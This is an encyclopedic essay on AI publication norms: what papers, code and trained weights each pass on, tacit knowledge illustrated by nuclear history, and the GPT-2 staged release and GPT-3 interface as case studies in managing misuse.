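# Publication norms for AI research when the usable know-how is in the trained model weights

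## What a paper, code and trained weights each pass on

Publication norms are the customs and rules researchers follow in deciding what work to share, with whom and when. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers usually share their work openly. A team presents a paper about a new method at a conference and puts the code, and often the trained model, on a public website for anyone to download. Since 2019 some researchers and companies have been less open because they feared misuse of what they shared. Shevlane, whose Oxford doctoral thesis *The Artefacts of Intelligence* draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, knew of no earlier attempt to change the field's publication norms because of risk.

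Researchers in other sciences have also had to decide whether to publish risky work. Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the neutron chain reaction in 1933, urged colleagues not to publish on it. In 2011 a United States advisory board recommended against publishing two papers on making H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals. A physics or biology paper describes a process that readers must still carry out themselves, whereas a trained AI model is a file that anyone with a copy, some code and a large enough computer can use at once.

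### Principle, technology and know-how

A principle is a general scientific finding or idea that a paper can state, such as "larger models trained on more text predict better". A technology is a working device, program or process built on a principle. Know-how is the practical skill and detail that people need to make a technology work, and much of it is never written down.

Tacit knowledge is the part of know-how that people hold and pass on through practice and contact. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist turned philosopher, whose book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can recognize a friend's face among a thousand strangers but usually cannot say which features they recognized. Similarly, someone who has learned the physics of balance from a book will still fall off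 a bicycle. If Polanyi was right, a published method is always an incomplete account of what the scientist did.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) drew on the historical record and weapons designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to designing nuclear weapons. If all design work stopped and the designers trained no successors, they wrote, the weapons would in an important though qualified sense have been uninvented. Anyone who later wanted to build them again would have to do something closer to inventing than to copying.

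Part of their evidence came from the Manhattan Project. They wrote in The Independent that its physicists had at first expected the hard part to be producing plutonium or enriched uranium, and had thought designing the bomb would be a minor matter. Edward Teller recalled that Eugene Wigner advised him not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because the work there would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

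Detailed instructions did not close the gap either. In June 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave a Soviet courier his attempt at a comprehensive description of the bomb, with a detailed diagram (MacKenzie 1996, *Knowing Machines*). The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. On its own, this four-year delay is weak evidence about tacit knowledge, because the Soviet programme also had to produce plutonium. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis) lists requirements for a would-be nuclear state, from fissile material and processing plants to money and institutions able to manage a large construction project. A shortage of any of them would cause delay.

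Iran's centrifuge programme, described in *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007), is a cleaner example. The engineers had the materials and plenty of information, yet many of their centrifuges went out of balance and destroyed themselves. The technicians had been assembling the parts with bare hands, and traces of sweat and skin were enough to unbalance a rotor turning 60,000 to 80,000 times a minute. The example also shows the limit of the argument, since the engineers found the remedy, fabric gloves, by trial and error, losing some centrifuges and probably a few weeks. Missing know-how slows a newcomer down and makes time with experienced people valuable. Carrigan found that most successful nuclear states sent part of their first generation of scientists to foreign laboratories for such training.

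### How training produces weights

A language model takes in text and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words, represented as numbers. The model combines these numbers, by multiplying and adding, with billions of others called weights or parameters. Before training, the weights are random and the predictions are useless.

During training, a program takes a stretch of real text, has the model predict the next token, and computes the loss, a score for how wrong the prediction was. It then works out which small change to each weight would have lowered the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the process many times over. A model needs little more than grammar to get the easy predictions right, but Shevlane explains that it has to learn something about how the world works to lower the loss further. Developers usually add a second stage,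 which *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes as further training that steers the model towards outputs that human raters score highly.

A model's developers do not write its weights by hand and cannot say in words what most of them do. In that respect the weights resemble the cyclist's skill. But MacKenzie and Spinardi defined explicit knowledge as whatever people can store, copy and transfer, in the words Carrigan quotes, "by impersonal means, such as in written documents or computer files", and a file of weights meets that definition. A newcomer can therefore run a trained model without finding someone with the skill and learning from them.

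### The layers of a release

A research team can release its paper, code and trained weights separately, and each leaves the recipient with different work to do. The table simplifies Seger and colleagues' longer guide to model components.

| Layer | What it contains | What the recipient must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | A principle, in a sentence or two | A method for applying it, and everything below |
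| Paper | The method, the main settings and the results | Working code, the settings left out, data, computing and know-how |
| Code | Programs that define the model's structure, prepare data and run the training | Data, computing and any settings the code omits |
| Data | The text, images or measurements used in training | Code, settings and computing |
| Training recipe | The data, settings and procedure of the actual training run | Computing, and staff who can keep a large run going |
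| Weights | The numbers that training arrived at | Code that defines the model's structure and runs it, and a computer with enough memory |

Some of the most valuable items are small. Hyperparameters are the settings a developer fixes before training, such as the number of layers in the model. Finding good ones takes many costly trial runs, so a recipient who gets the final values can skip that search and train a better model for the same money. The written guidelines for human raters are similarly valuable because they show how to collect good training data from people.

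Weights are a list of numbers, useless without the code that combines them. With that code, Seger and colleagues note, anyone can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small amount of new data, using very little computing power. Downloads do not include tacit knowledge, which they list as a separate component. Certain engineers inside AI laboratories have this knowledge and outsiders do not, and it is often helpful and sometimes necessary for training advanced models.

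In practice, releases are seldom complete. According to Shevlane, Google and Facebook have trained models on in-house datasets that they did not share. He also describes how the field came to treat weights as part of an ordinary publication. Sharing code was enough while readers could rerun it. Once a training run took many weeks and thousands of dollars or more, colleagues could check the result only with the finished model, so they began to expect researchers to upload it.

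### What a paper leaves out

Two studies from 2026 bear on how much a laboratory holds back when it publishes a paper but keeps the weights. Both concern AI agents, programs in which a language model writes and runs code over many steps.

*The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) checked the text of 23 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, against 8,921 reproduction requirements that experts had already drawn up. The papers fully specified 45.4% of the requirements and left the rest absent or incomplete, even though many authors at the conference also share their code. For requirements that concerned writing code, the share fully specified fell to 37.3%. Missing hyperparameters made up about a quarter of all the gaps.

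Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked in *What Papers Don't Tell You* whether an agent can fill such gaps. They borrowed three kinds of tacit knowledge from the sociologist Harry Collins and gave each a practical definition. Relational knowledge is what authors omit because they assume readers know the earlier work, and an agent can recover it from the papers and code that the target paper cites. Somatic knowledge comes from experience, and here it covers what an agent can settle only by running its code and looking at the errors and scores. Collective knowledge is the set of conventions a research community shares, such as standard ways of preparing data. An agent can infer these conventions only by comparing many implementations.

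The PaperRepro system has a component for each kind. It sorts the code of related papers into parts it can reuse, parts it must adapt and parts it must write from scratch, and assembles a first version. It then repeatedly runs and repairs that version. It also uses a store of common practices that it built earlier by reproducing 191 other papers. The test set held 40 recent papers on recommendation systems, time series and graph learning. The measure was the difference between the rebuilt program's score and the official program's score, as a percentage of the larger one. Code that would not run counted as a difference of 100%.

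PaperRepro's average gap was 10.04%. The best earlier system, AutoReproduce, averaged 34.7%, and a general-purpose coding agent about 80%, although all three used the same model, Claude Opus 4.5. PaperRepro's gap ranged from about 3% in long-term forecasting to 25% in anomaly detection. When Li and colleagues removed the loop of running and repairing, the gap on the recommendation papers rose from 10.8% to 49.6%, the largest loss from removing any one component. Trial and error contributed more than reading did, much as it had for Iran's engineers.

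These figures suggest that withholding a paper's code holds back less than it used to, at least in fields like these three, but they do not apply to every withheld model. More than 70% of the code that PaperRepro first assembled for recommendation and time-series papers came from other groups' published programs, so the method depends on most people in a field sharing their code. Rebuilt code can also match a paper's score without matching its method, although three experts per task rated the rebuilt code at 8.5 out of 10 on average. The study's definition of tacit knowledge covers only decisions that an agent can recover given enough material, which excludes anything that only the researchers will ever know. For a model that costs millions of dollars to train, each failed attempt in a repair loop is a serious expense, and there may be no comparable public code to start from.

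### What the weights save

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in 2020, is a convenient example. It has 175 billion weights (N), and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens (D). OpenAI kept the weights and let people use the model through an interface, so the recipient of the weights in this example is imaginary.

A common approximation gives the cost in arithmetic operations. To produce one token, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Training on one token takes the same 2N for the prediction and about twice as much again to work out how each weight should change, or 6N in all. Training on D tokens therefore costs about 6ND:

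6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations.

Training GPT-3 took six operations per parameter for each training token. With 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, that comes to 3.15 × 10²³ operations. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter, or 3.5 × 10¹¹. Someone who received the weights could therefore generate about 900 billion tokens before using as much computation as the training did. In March 2021, according to Shevlane, GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day for all its users together. At roughly four tokens to three words, they would have needed about five months to generate 900 billion tokens.

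Changing the model is cheaper still. Fine-tuning takes 6N operations per token, the same as the original training. Fine-tuning on 3 million tokens, several dozen books' worth of text, therefore takes 1/100,000 of the computing used for the original training on 300 billion tokens. Shevlane cites an outside estimate of around $5 million for the computing that trained GPT-3. At the same price per operation, the fine-tuning would cost about $50.

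The arithmetic omits expenses for both the recipient and the developer. A recipient needs hardware that can hold the model, which at two bytes per weight is 350 gigabytes, far more than a home computer's memory. Fine-tuning every weight takes several times that, and generating text one token at a time uses chips less efficiently than training does. The developer's omitted expenses are probably much larger. The $5 million covers one successful run, but not the staff, the collection and cleaning of data, or the failed runs. Outsiders can't easily total a company's failures, but the agent experiments that Liu and colleagues analysed give a rough indication of their share. In 24,008 attempts by 21 AI models at a set of machine-learning research tasks, failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the money spent. Those were short tasks for software agents, so the percentage is a poor guide to a human laboratory's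 budget, but failures could plausibly account for most of the spending in research of any kind.

Someone who receives a model's weights benefits from the money spent on training without gaining the developers' experience. The weights are the result of the training run and don't show which settings the team tried and dropped, how it filtered the data, or what it did when the loss jumped halfway through. With only the weights, the recipient can run the model, adapt it and study it. They can also distil it, which means training another model on its outputs so that the new model acquires similar abilities. To build a stronger successor, they would still need their own know-how and computing power.

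### Information, tools and the rules for sharing them

A file of trained weights is both information that people can inspect, copy and share, and a tool that, on the right computer, can draft an essay or sort social media posts by their politics. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, bases his argument on this distinction. A developer who uploads the weights gives away both. Under what Shevlane calls structured access, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and answers requests through an interface, so people can use the tool without getting the information. He compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building and that the owner can cancel.

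Releasing information while withholding the dangerous part works for facts. A sniffer dog, for example, lets the police learn whether a bag holds explosives without learning what else is in it. Shevlane argues that this approach fails for "how to" information, because no separate part of a model corresponds to its harmful uses. Users either know too little to operate the model or know enough to use it however they like. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose outputs could be offensive. Its developers published the model but left out the final piece of code, which produces text. The chatbot didn't work without that code, but users who found a substitute online had the whole thing.

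Information is also hard to govern because recipients can pass it on and the giver cannot take it back. Offering a model through an interface avoids both problems for the model itself, but gives the developer no control over the ideas in an accompanying paper, which anyone may apply.

Written or unwritten rules govern decisions of this kind. Stephen Hilgartner, who studied the Human Genome Project, calls a set of such rules a knowledge-control regime, which, as Shevlane quotes him, "allocates entitlements and burdens pertaining to knowledge". Examples include patents, military classification and the confidentiality between therapist and patient. Some regimes restrict knowledge and others spread it, but each determines who has a right to see something, who has a duty to share it, and who is free to use it without asking. United States export law has distinguished between published research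 and model weights in this way.

The main regime for sharing AI research is the conference paper. After publication, its authors can ask only for a citation and have no say in how others apply the idea. A second, informal regime expects them to upload their code and models too. Shevlane points out that both exist to help scientists check and extend each other's work, and that neither takes risks to society into account. A trained model can therefore be released under rules designed for descriptions of experiments. He writes that AI systems have "a kind of 'diplomatic immunity'", since reviewers ask whether the results hold up, not what others could do with the system.

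### Whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more

Knowing what a paper, its code and its trained weights each pass on is not enough to decide whether to release them, because the same material can help both people who want to cause harm and people who want to prevent it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors on each side.

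Publication adds little to what attackers can do if they could discover the knowledge themselves or get it from one another. Later writers use the term "marginal risk" for the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. The effect of publication also depends on whether attackers can absorb and apply what they receive. This depends on whether they follow and understand the research, whether defensive knowledge can be used to attack, and how complete the published material is. A paper that contains everything needed helps them much more than one that still requires large investments and further expertise. The people who gain most from a publication are therefore those skilled enough to use the result but not skilled enough to have found it.

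The same questions apply to defenders, along with three about the remedy: how many people will work on a fix once they know of the problem, whether an effective fix exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. A programmer can often write a patch for a software flaw within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it, which is why computer security has a tradition of disclosure. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper that showed how to derive a building's master key from any ordinary key in the same system. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks in each building with ones that have no master key.

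They judged that the security benefits of openness are probably weaker in AI than in computer security. Their argument is theoretical, with no measurements, and it does not consider accidents or the benefits of publication unrelated to security, such as scientific progress and economic growth. Released weights do support their view in one respect. As Seger and colleagues observe, a developer who corrects a flaw cannot make anyone install the new version, and malicious users have good reason to keep the old one.

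In this framework, basic results mostly help groups that already have data, computing power and skill. People with less of each can use code and trained weights, and people with almost none can use a simple tool. Shevlane and Dafoe add that a paper published alone often prompts others to build the missing tools, so the difference between these layers may shrink over time.

Researchers often defend a release by arguing that another group would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to set that argument aside and ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt. This is their most disputable advice. It is sensible for a conference or a government, whose rules bind many people at once, but harder for a single laboratory to follow, because if its competitors do publish, its restraint only delays publication.

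## GPT-2: a paper published and the largest model held back

In 2019 OpenAI, a San Francisco research company that began as a non-profit, published a paper about a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the strongest version of the model. It had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company's blog post of 14 February, explained the decision. OpenAI released the paper, a program for generating text and the smallest of four versions of the model. It withheld the three larger versions, the training data and the training code.

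In May the company described its plan as staged release, which means publishing smaller or weaker versions of a model before stronger ones. It wanted to give people time to study each version and discuss its effects before the next one came out.

| 2019 | Weights in the model released | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The paper and the program for generating text |
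| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, part of the training data and a simple detector of generated text |
| August | 774 million | A first report and a template contract for sharing models with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and the final report |

OpenAI's early posts gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.

### Why OpenAI held the model back

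OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online, automate abusive or fake social media posts, and write spam and phishing messages. Text of this quality was new. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern recalled searching the output of a dialogue system in late 2016 for a single plausible sentence. The former intern was shocked by GPT-2's coherent story about English-speaking unicorns. But some of the model's stories had fires burning under water. By OpenAI's account, it produced reasonable text about half the time on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, and did worse on technical ones.

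Shevlane's interviews revealed motives that the announcement left out. A senior OpenAI employee remembered people telling him not to release the model before the November 2018 American elections. He also said the decision was partly symbolic, because he expected much more capable systems within five years and wanted the field to practise caution before it needed to. OpenAI staff also expected Google to publish in the usual way and wanted to raise the risks first. In January 2019, Google researchers had mentioned "generating realistic, long articles" as an exciting use of a related system.

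### What OpenAI found out about misuse

OpenAI's evidence is in its final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). The researchers sorted possible misusers into people with little skill, programmers able to build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state agencies. They then monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation.

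Solaiman and colleagues found some people discussing misuse, apparently because of the press coverage, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. By November OpenAI had seen talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, documentation or actual misuse. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the threat from less skilled people was less immediate than they had thought. They could learn almost nothing about state agencies from monitoring forums, and they knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

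Four outside research groups studied the larger versions under contract. A team at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing and generated propaganda for each ideology. Misuse was therefore feasible, even if nobody on the forums was attempting it. A Cornell team asked people to rate the credibility of generated text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small gap between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model.

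OpenAI's best detector was right about 95% of the time, but the company had estimated in its August update that a working system would probably need 99.9% accuracy or more. If errors were equally likely on human and generated text, a website with a million human-written posts would wrongly flag 50,000 of them at 95% accuracy and 1,000 at 99.9%.

Solaiman and colleagues also found that detectors trained on text from smaller versions did worse on text from larger ones. This is a problem for staged release because defenders have only the small versions in the early stages. OpenAI had partly solved it in May by publishing sample texts from all four versions, so outsiders could train a detector on the full model's output without its weights.

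### The groups that rebuilt it

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had independently rebuilt GPT-2 from public information.

The Grover models came out in late May, less than two months after work on them began. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, built them by training systems like GPT-2 on news articles. Given a headline and a web address, Grover generated a matching story. Readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than human-written propaganda. The team also adapted the models into detectors, the largest of which identified Grover's own text with 92% accuracy.

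Rowan Zellers, the lead author, told Shevlane that the biggest danger was not releasing such models, since researchers would then have no defence ready when adversaries built their own. His colleagues had first asked to study GPT-2. OpenAI offered them only a demonstration of a smaller version, without the weights or any way to change how the model selected words, so they built their own. They published small generators, detectors of every size and the complete training code. They held back the largest generator, as OpenAI had, but sent it to researchers who asked by email, after Zellers looked up their names on Google. In September they released it to everyone, on the grounds that similar models were already public.

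The evidence for using a generator as its own detector was mixed. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on extremist writing made its text much harder for Grover to recognize. OpenAI built its best detector on RoBERTa, which does not generate text, and it outperformed detectors of the same size built on GPT-2. To train it, defenders needed samples of GPT-2's output but not GPT-2's weights.

In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had rebuilt the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He estimated that the code OpenAI had released was 80% of what he needed. The project took him around 200 hours, plus about $43,000 worth of computing that Google provided free. According to Leahy's *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), training the model took about a week.

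Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, explained the risks of disinformation to Leahy but did not fully persuade him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of very advanced AI, then told Leahy that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm. The researcher thought the important thing was a custom of letting laboratories take their time over a release, which the field would need when systems became more dangerous. Leahy agreed and kept his largest model private. His *Addendum* to the announcement reported that the model performed significantly worse than GPT-2. Zellers thought Leahy had got nearly everything right but had used too little data.

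The first comparable weights that anyone could download appeared in August. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, adapted Grover's code to train a model that generally matched or beat OpenAI's second-largest version, but not its largest, on tests of word prediction. In *OpenGPT-2* (2019) they wrote that many other people could do the same, since they themselves had no previous experience of language modelling. They also repeated Grover's argument that large models are the best tool for detecting generated text.

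In their announcement, they first put the cost at $500,000, the value of the free computing they had received from Google. That sum covered ten models, the first of which turned out to be the best. The average of $50,000 a model is at the top of Shevlane's estimate of $25,000 to $50,000 for reproducing GPT-2. Gokaslan thought someone willing to wait more than a month could do it for under $10,000.

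In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, which had 1.6 billion weights and let users specify a style, such as posts from a forum about conspiracy theories. Critics of OpenAI had said GPT-2 was too hard to control to be much use to malicious people, and CTRL partly removed that obstacle.

### Why staged release depends on other groups

Anyone rebuilding GPT-2 needed code, data and computing. OpenAI had published much of the code, the text was on the public web, and a company or well-funded university group could afford the computing. In these conditions, withholding the weights delays their spread only until the least cautious group able to rebuild the model publishes its version. Anyone can then download it, including people who could never have built it.

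The difficulty grows with the number of groups. Suppose each group has a 90% chance of holding back for six months and they decide independently. The chance that all of them hold back is 0.9⁶, or about 53%, with six groups and about 12% with twenty.

The groups did not act independently, which helped OpenAI. Hugging Face, a company known for sharing models openly, said it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. AI21, an Israeli company, released only a small version of its own model out of respect for OpenAI's staff, although it considered the fake-news risk overstated. Shevlane attributes much of this restraint to how companies work. They review papers before publication, can overrule their researchers, and employ lawyers and press officers who worry about controversy. Universities have much less control over what their researchers publish, and academic careers depend on publishing.

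Some companies also had reasons to help others rebuild GPT-2. Nvidia, which sells the chips used for training, built a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion weights and released the training code without the weights. Google wanted researchers to use its own chips, and it provided free computing to Leahy, the Brown students, and the Grover and CTRL projects. Gokaslan recalled that the head of the Google programme had asked the students to release their model quietly.

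Groups can coordinate only if they know about one another's work. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that they mostly could not find out how far replication efforts had got. None of the teams behind Grover, OpenGPT-2 and CTRL consulted OpenAI's policy staff before releasing their work. The final report acknowledged that "security through obscurity" could not stop a motivated group from rebuilding the larger versions, since OpenAI had already described the model and released a small version.

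A staged release can also fail without anyone rebuilding the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that in 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the weights, and someone leaked them after 12 days.

### DialoGPT: leaving out one component

Microsoft instead released DialoGPT without the code that produces the chatbot's replies. This code, called a decoder, is a short program that repeatedly uses the model's probabilities to choose the next word and adds it to the text. The researchers, who had trained the chatbot on Reddit conversations, warned that it might give biased replies or agree with unethical statements.

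The chatbot needs a decoder to produce any reply, whether a joke, a restaurant recommendation or an insult. Shevlane notes that one of the researchers linked to replacement decoders from the project's own page. Leaving out the decoder therefore kept away people who could not or would not install another program, whatever they wanted the chatbot for. This may have prevented some careless use, but a determined abuser could install a replacement as easily as an honest researcher could.

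### The objections and OpenAI's replies

Some critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) cites the researcher Zachary Lipton, who suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype. Others complained that journalists had tried GPT-2 before scientists could. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, objected to hints of danger without evidence.

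OpenAI had called its decision to hold back the largest model an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. A laboratory that calls its own model newly dangerous can hardly avoid suspicion of seeking publicity, since it is also claiming an advance. Whatever the motive, the publicity worked against the policy. OpenAI blamed press attention for the forum discussions of misuse, and Leahy said the mystique around GPT-2 had made rebuilding it more attractive.

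A more practical complaint was that researchers could not check or extend work on a model they did not have. One researcher told Shevlane that a model's capabilities, good and bad, become clear only when many people can try it. OpenAI responded with its four partnerships and pointed out that each additional partner made a leak or theft more likely. OpenAI chose who could examine the model. Its contracts required partners to submit each manuscript 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and OpenAI could refuse permission to publish on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that auditors would not fear losing it over unflattering results.

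Critics also thought the danger was exaggerated. One joked on Twitter that GPT-2 had become dangerous by beating the previous record on a standard test of word prediction by 0.8 points. The joke is weak evidence, because the test does not measure how well a model writes propaganda, but OpenAI's monitoring did support the critics' view of GPT-2 itself. OpenAI replied that the field would eventually need rules for such cases. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* took the company's side, arguing that AI research could not progress sustainably without considering how people might misuse released models.

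### What changing the norms would involve

Whittlestone and Ovadya took no position on GPT-2. They thought people disagreed about such cases because of different beliefs about three things. The first was risk, since misuse can do harm but secrecy can concentrate power in a few wealthy laboratories. The second was whether holding back achieves anything if somebody else will publish. The third was how soon much more dangerous systems would arrive, because rules that aren't needed yet may take years to develop.

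They listed five questions for anyone who wanted to change publication norms:

- What options are there for releasing research?
- When should researchers use each option?
- What process should lead to the decision?
- Who should take part in it?
- Who should manage and pay for all this?

They divided the options by what researchers release, when, and to whom. OpenAI had tried all three, with smaller versions, a nine-month schedule and selected partners. It had no shared answer to the other four questions. OpenAI itself decided when to release each version and paid for the supporting research, and no outside body could review its decisions. Biology and computer security had institutions for this kind of work, such as specialist organizations that classify microorganisms by risk.

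Whittlestone and Ovadya also pointed out that laboratories were already leaving things out of their releases, often for practical or commercial reasons. They suggested assessing risk at the start of a project as well as before publication, but acknowledged that this is hard when researchers are developing general capabilities with many possible uses.

### What nine months of delay achieved

Staged release slowed the spread of GPT-2. About six months passed between the announcement and the Brown students' release of comparable weights. Staged release also influenced other companies for a time. In early 2020 Google withheld a chatbot model with 2.6 billion weights, citing safety and bias, and Microsoft withheld a language model with 17 billion. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that Microsoft withheld its model because of concerns about generated text.

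No one knows whether the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI had reported no misuse by November, even though comparable models had been public since August, which suggests that an earlier release would have done little visible damage. But a few months is a short time to build a disinformation operation, and OpenAI could not observe the people best able to build one.

GPT-2's lack of visible harm may be due more to its limited abilities than to how OpenAI released it, which further limits what can be learned from the case. GPT-3, described a year later, had more than 100 times as many weights. Reproducing GPT-2 cost tens of thousands of dollars in 2019, but by 2025 the engineer Andrej Karpathy had titled a project "The Best ChatGPT That $100 Can Buy" (listed in the *‘GPT-2’ directory*).

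Staged release also assumes that people can predict a larger version's dangers from a smaller one. The assumption held for credibility, since the Cornell scores rose gradually with model size. But if a dangerous ability appeared only in the largest version, months of watching people use the smaller ones would not reveal it.

The cost of training determined how many groups OpenAI had to persuade. GPT-2 was cheap enough that students could rebuild it with donated computing. GPT-3 cost millions of dollars to train, so far fewer groups could rebuild it.

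## GPT-3: a method published and a model kept behind an interface

In May 2020, OpenAI published a paper that explained how it had built GPT-3 and reported the results. In June, it opened an application programming interface (API), which let other people's programs send text to GPT-3 and receive a continuation. OpenAI kept the model's weights on its own servers.

GPT-3 had almost the same structure as GPT-2, but OpenAI made it far larger and trained it on about 50 times as much text. Users could give it a few examples of a task instead of fine-tuning it. Given "sea otter" and its French translation, for example, GPT-3 could translate "cheese". Developers had previously needed their own copy of a model to adapt it, but Shevlane argues that an interface became a practical substitute once a few examples were enough. Few people could have run the model themselves anyway, since the hardware cost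 hundreds of thousands of dollars by Connor Leahy's estimate.

In its announcement, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of releasing the weights. The income would help pay for its research, smaller companies could use a model they could not afford to run, and OpenAI could respond to misuse by changing who had access. Commercial and safety motives both favoured this decision, so it is hard to tell from it which mattered more. According to Shevlane, the interface began around January 2020 as a tool for staff who wanted to try the model, and the idea of selling it came soon afterwards. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and one employee said that having a product would help that relationship. In September 2020, Microsoft also obtained a licence to use GPT-3 in its own products (OpenAI, 2020).

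### Scaling laws and the delayed papers

Scaling laws are formulas that predict how a language model's loss falls with more weights, training text and computing power. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that the loss fell smoothly as each of these increased, and that design details such as the model's depth made little difference.

In Kaplan and colleagues' formula for computing power (C), the lowest achievable loss is proportional to C^−0.05, so ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by about 0.89. They also estimated that the best way to use extra power is to increase the number of weights as C^0.73 and the amount of text as C^0.27. On these figures, a laboratory with ten times the computing power should train a model about 5.4 times larger on about 1.9 times as much text.

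A competitor can use this principle for planning. It gives a rough way to divide the budget and some assurance that an expensive training run will produce a better model. The competitor still needs the text, chips and engineers, and the principle does not predict which new abilities a lower loss will bring. GPT-3 was far larger than any model Kaplan and colleagues had tested, the largest of which had 1.5 billion weights.

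OpenAI staff worried about publishing these results. Some people concerned about AI safety feared the papers would speed up work towards artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) before anyone knew how to make it safe. An employee told Shevlane that OpenAI had delayed the GPT-3 paper for this reason, but only by months, which "doesn't really count". Waiting was stressful because another laboratory might publish first. The staff also tried to make the paper dull. They filled it with graphs and analysis, gave little prominence to samples of the model's writing, and published no accompanying blog post.

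Another employee described the arguments over publishing the scaling-law papers. Publication could make the field more rigorous, because researchers would know roughly what loss to expect from an experiment. It could also persuade companies and governments to buy more computing power and start racing one another. The authors had a career interest in publishing too. The employee said the arguments were abstract and hard to settle, and that comparisons with earlier papers helped only a little.

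### How the interface controls use

GPT-3 became Shevlane's main early example of structured access. Under structured access, the developer tries to prevent harmful use and to stop users from getting around the restrictions by modifying or rebuilding the system. A developer who does not want a model to diagnose illnesses could remove medical text from its training data or refuse access to anyone who wants it for diagnosis. Neither measure works if users have the weights, because they can retrain the model or pass it to someone the developer refused.

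OpenAI at first gave only approved users access to GPT-3. From November 2021 anyone in a supported country could open an account, but developers still needed OpenAI's approval before launching an application. Reviewers asked who would use the application, how open-ended it was and how the developer would handle misuse. A chatbot that answered only mathematics questions was likely to pass, but one that let users generate any text was not. The rules also prohibited spam, harassment, political applications and automatic posting on social media.

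After launch, OpenAI used programs to classify the text going through the interface, including one for detecting political content. Staff also sometimes tested applications. If a developer broke the rules, OpenAI could close the account, and the developer could no longer use the model because they had no copy of it.

Shevlane describes one case that the monitoring caught and one that it missed. In April 2021, OpenAI found that some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children. It asked the game's makers to add a filter. Players then complained that the filter also blocked innocent phrases such as "8-year-old laptop".

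The previous summer Liam Porr, a student at Berkeley, got a doctoral student with access to run his prompts. For about two weeks he posted the resulting self-help articles online as if a person had written them, and one reached the top of Hacker News, a popular technology forum. He stopped of his own accord. The articles were harmless, but he deceived readers by posting them there and not saying that a model had written them. OpenAI could not see either of these things from the text.

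OpenAI (2024) later offered its own evidence that monitoring had worked. It told the United States government that it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt several state-linked groups that were using its later models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, to assist cyberattacks. It argued that if those groups had had the weights, they could have run the models on their own machines without OpenAI knowing. Monitoring use of the interface therefore has a real advantage over monitoring forums, which had revealed almost nothing about state agencies in the GPT-2 case. OpenAI's report doesn't show how many other groups escaped notice, or whether the ones it caught moved to another model.

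### Why an interface controls misuse better than staged release

One of the two reasons Shevlane gives for keeping a model behind an interface is that the developer can treat different uses of the same model differently. When OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2, it withheld them from people who wanted to write poetry as well as people who wanted to write propaganda, and the smaller versions were worse at nearly everything. With GPT-3, it could offer the largest version immediately and refuse particular applications.

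This also changed which risks the company considered. Its rules for GPT-3 covered sorting tweets by political opinion, extracting personal information and diagnosing illness, none of which it had discussed for GPT-2. Shevlane suspects that developers mainly pay attention to risks they have some way to control, though GPT-3 was also more capable and OpenAI had had longer to think.

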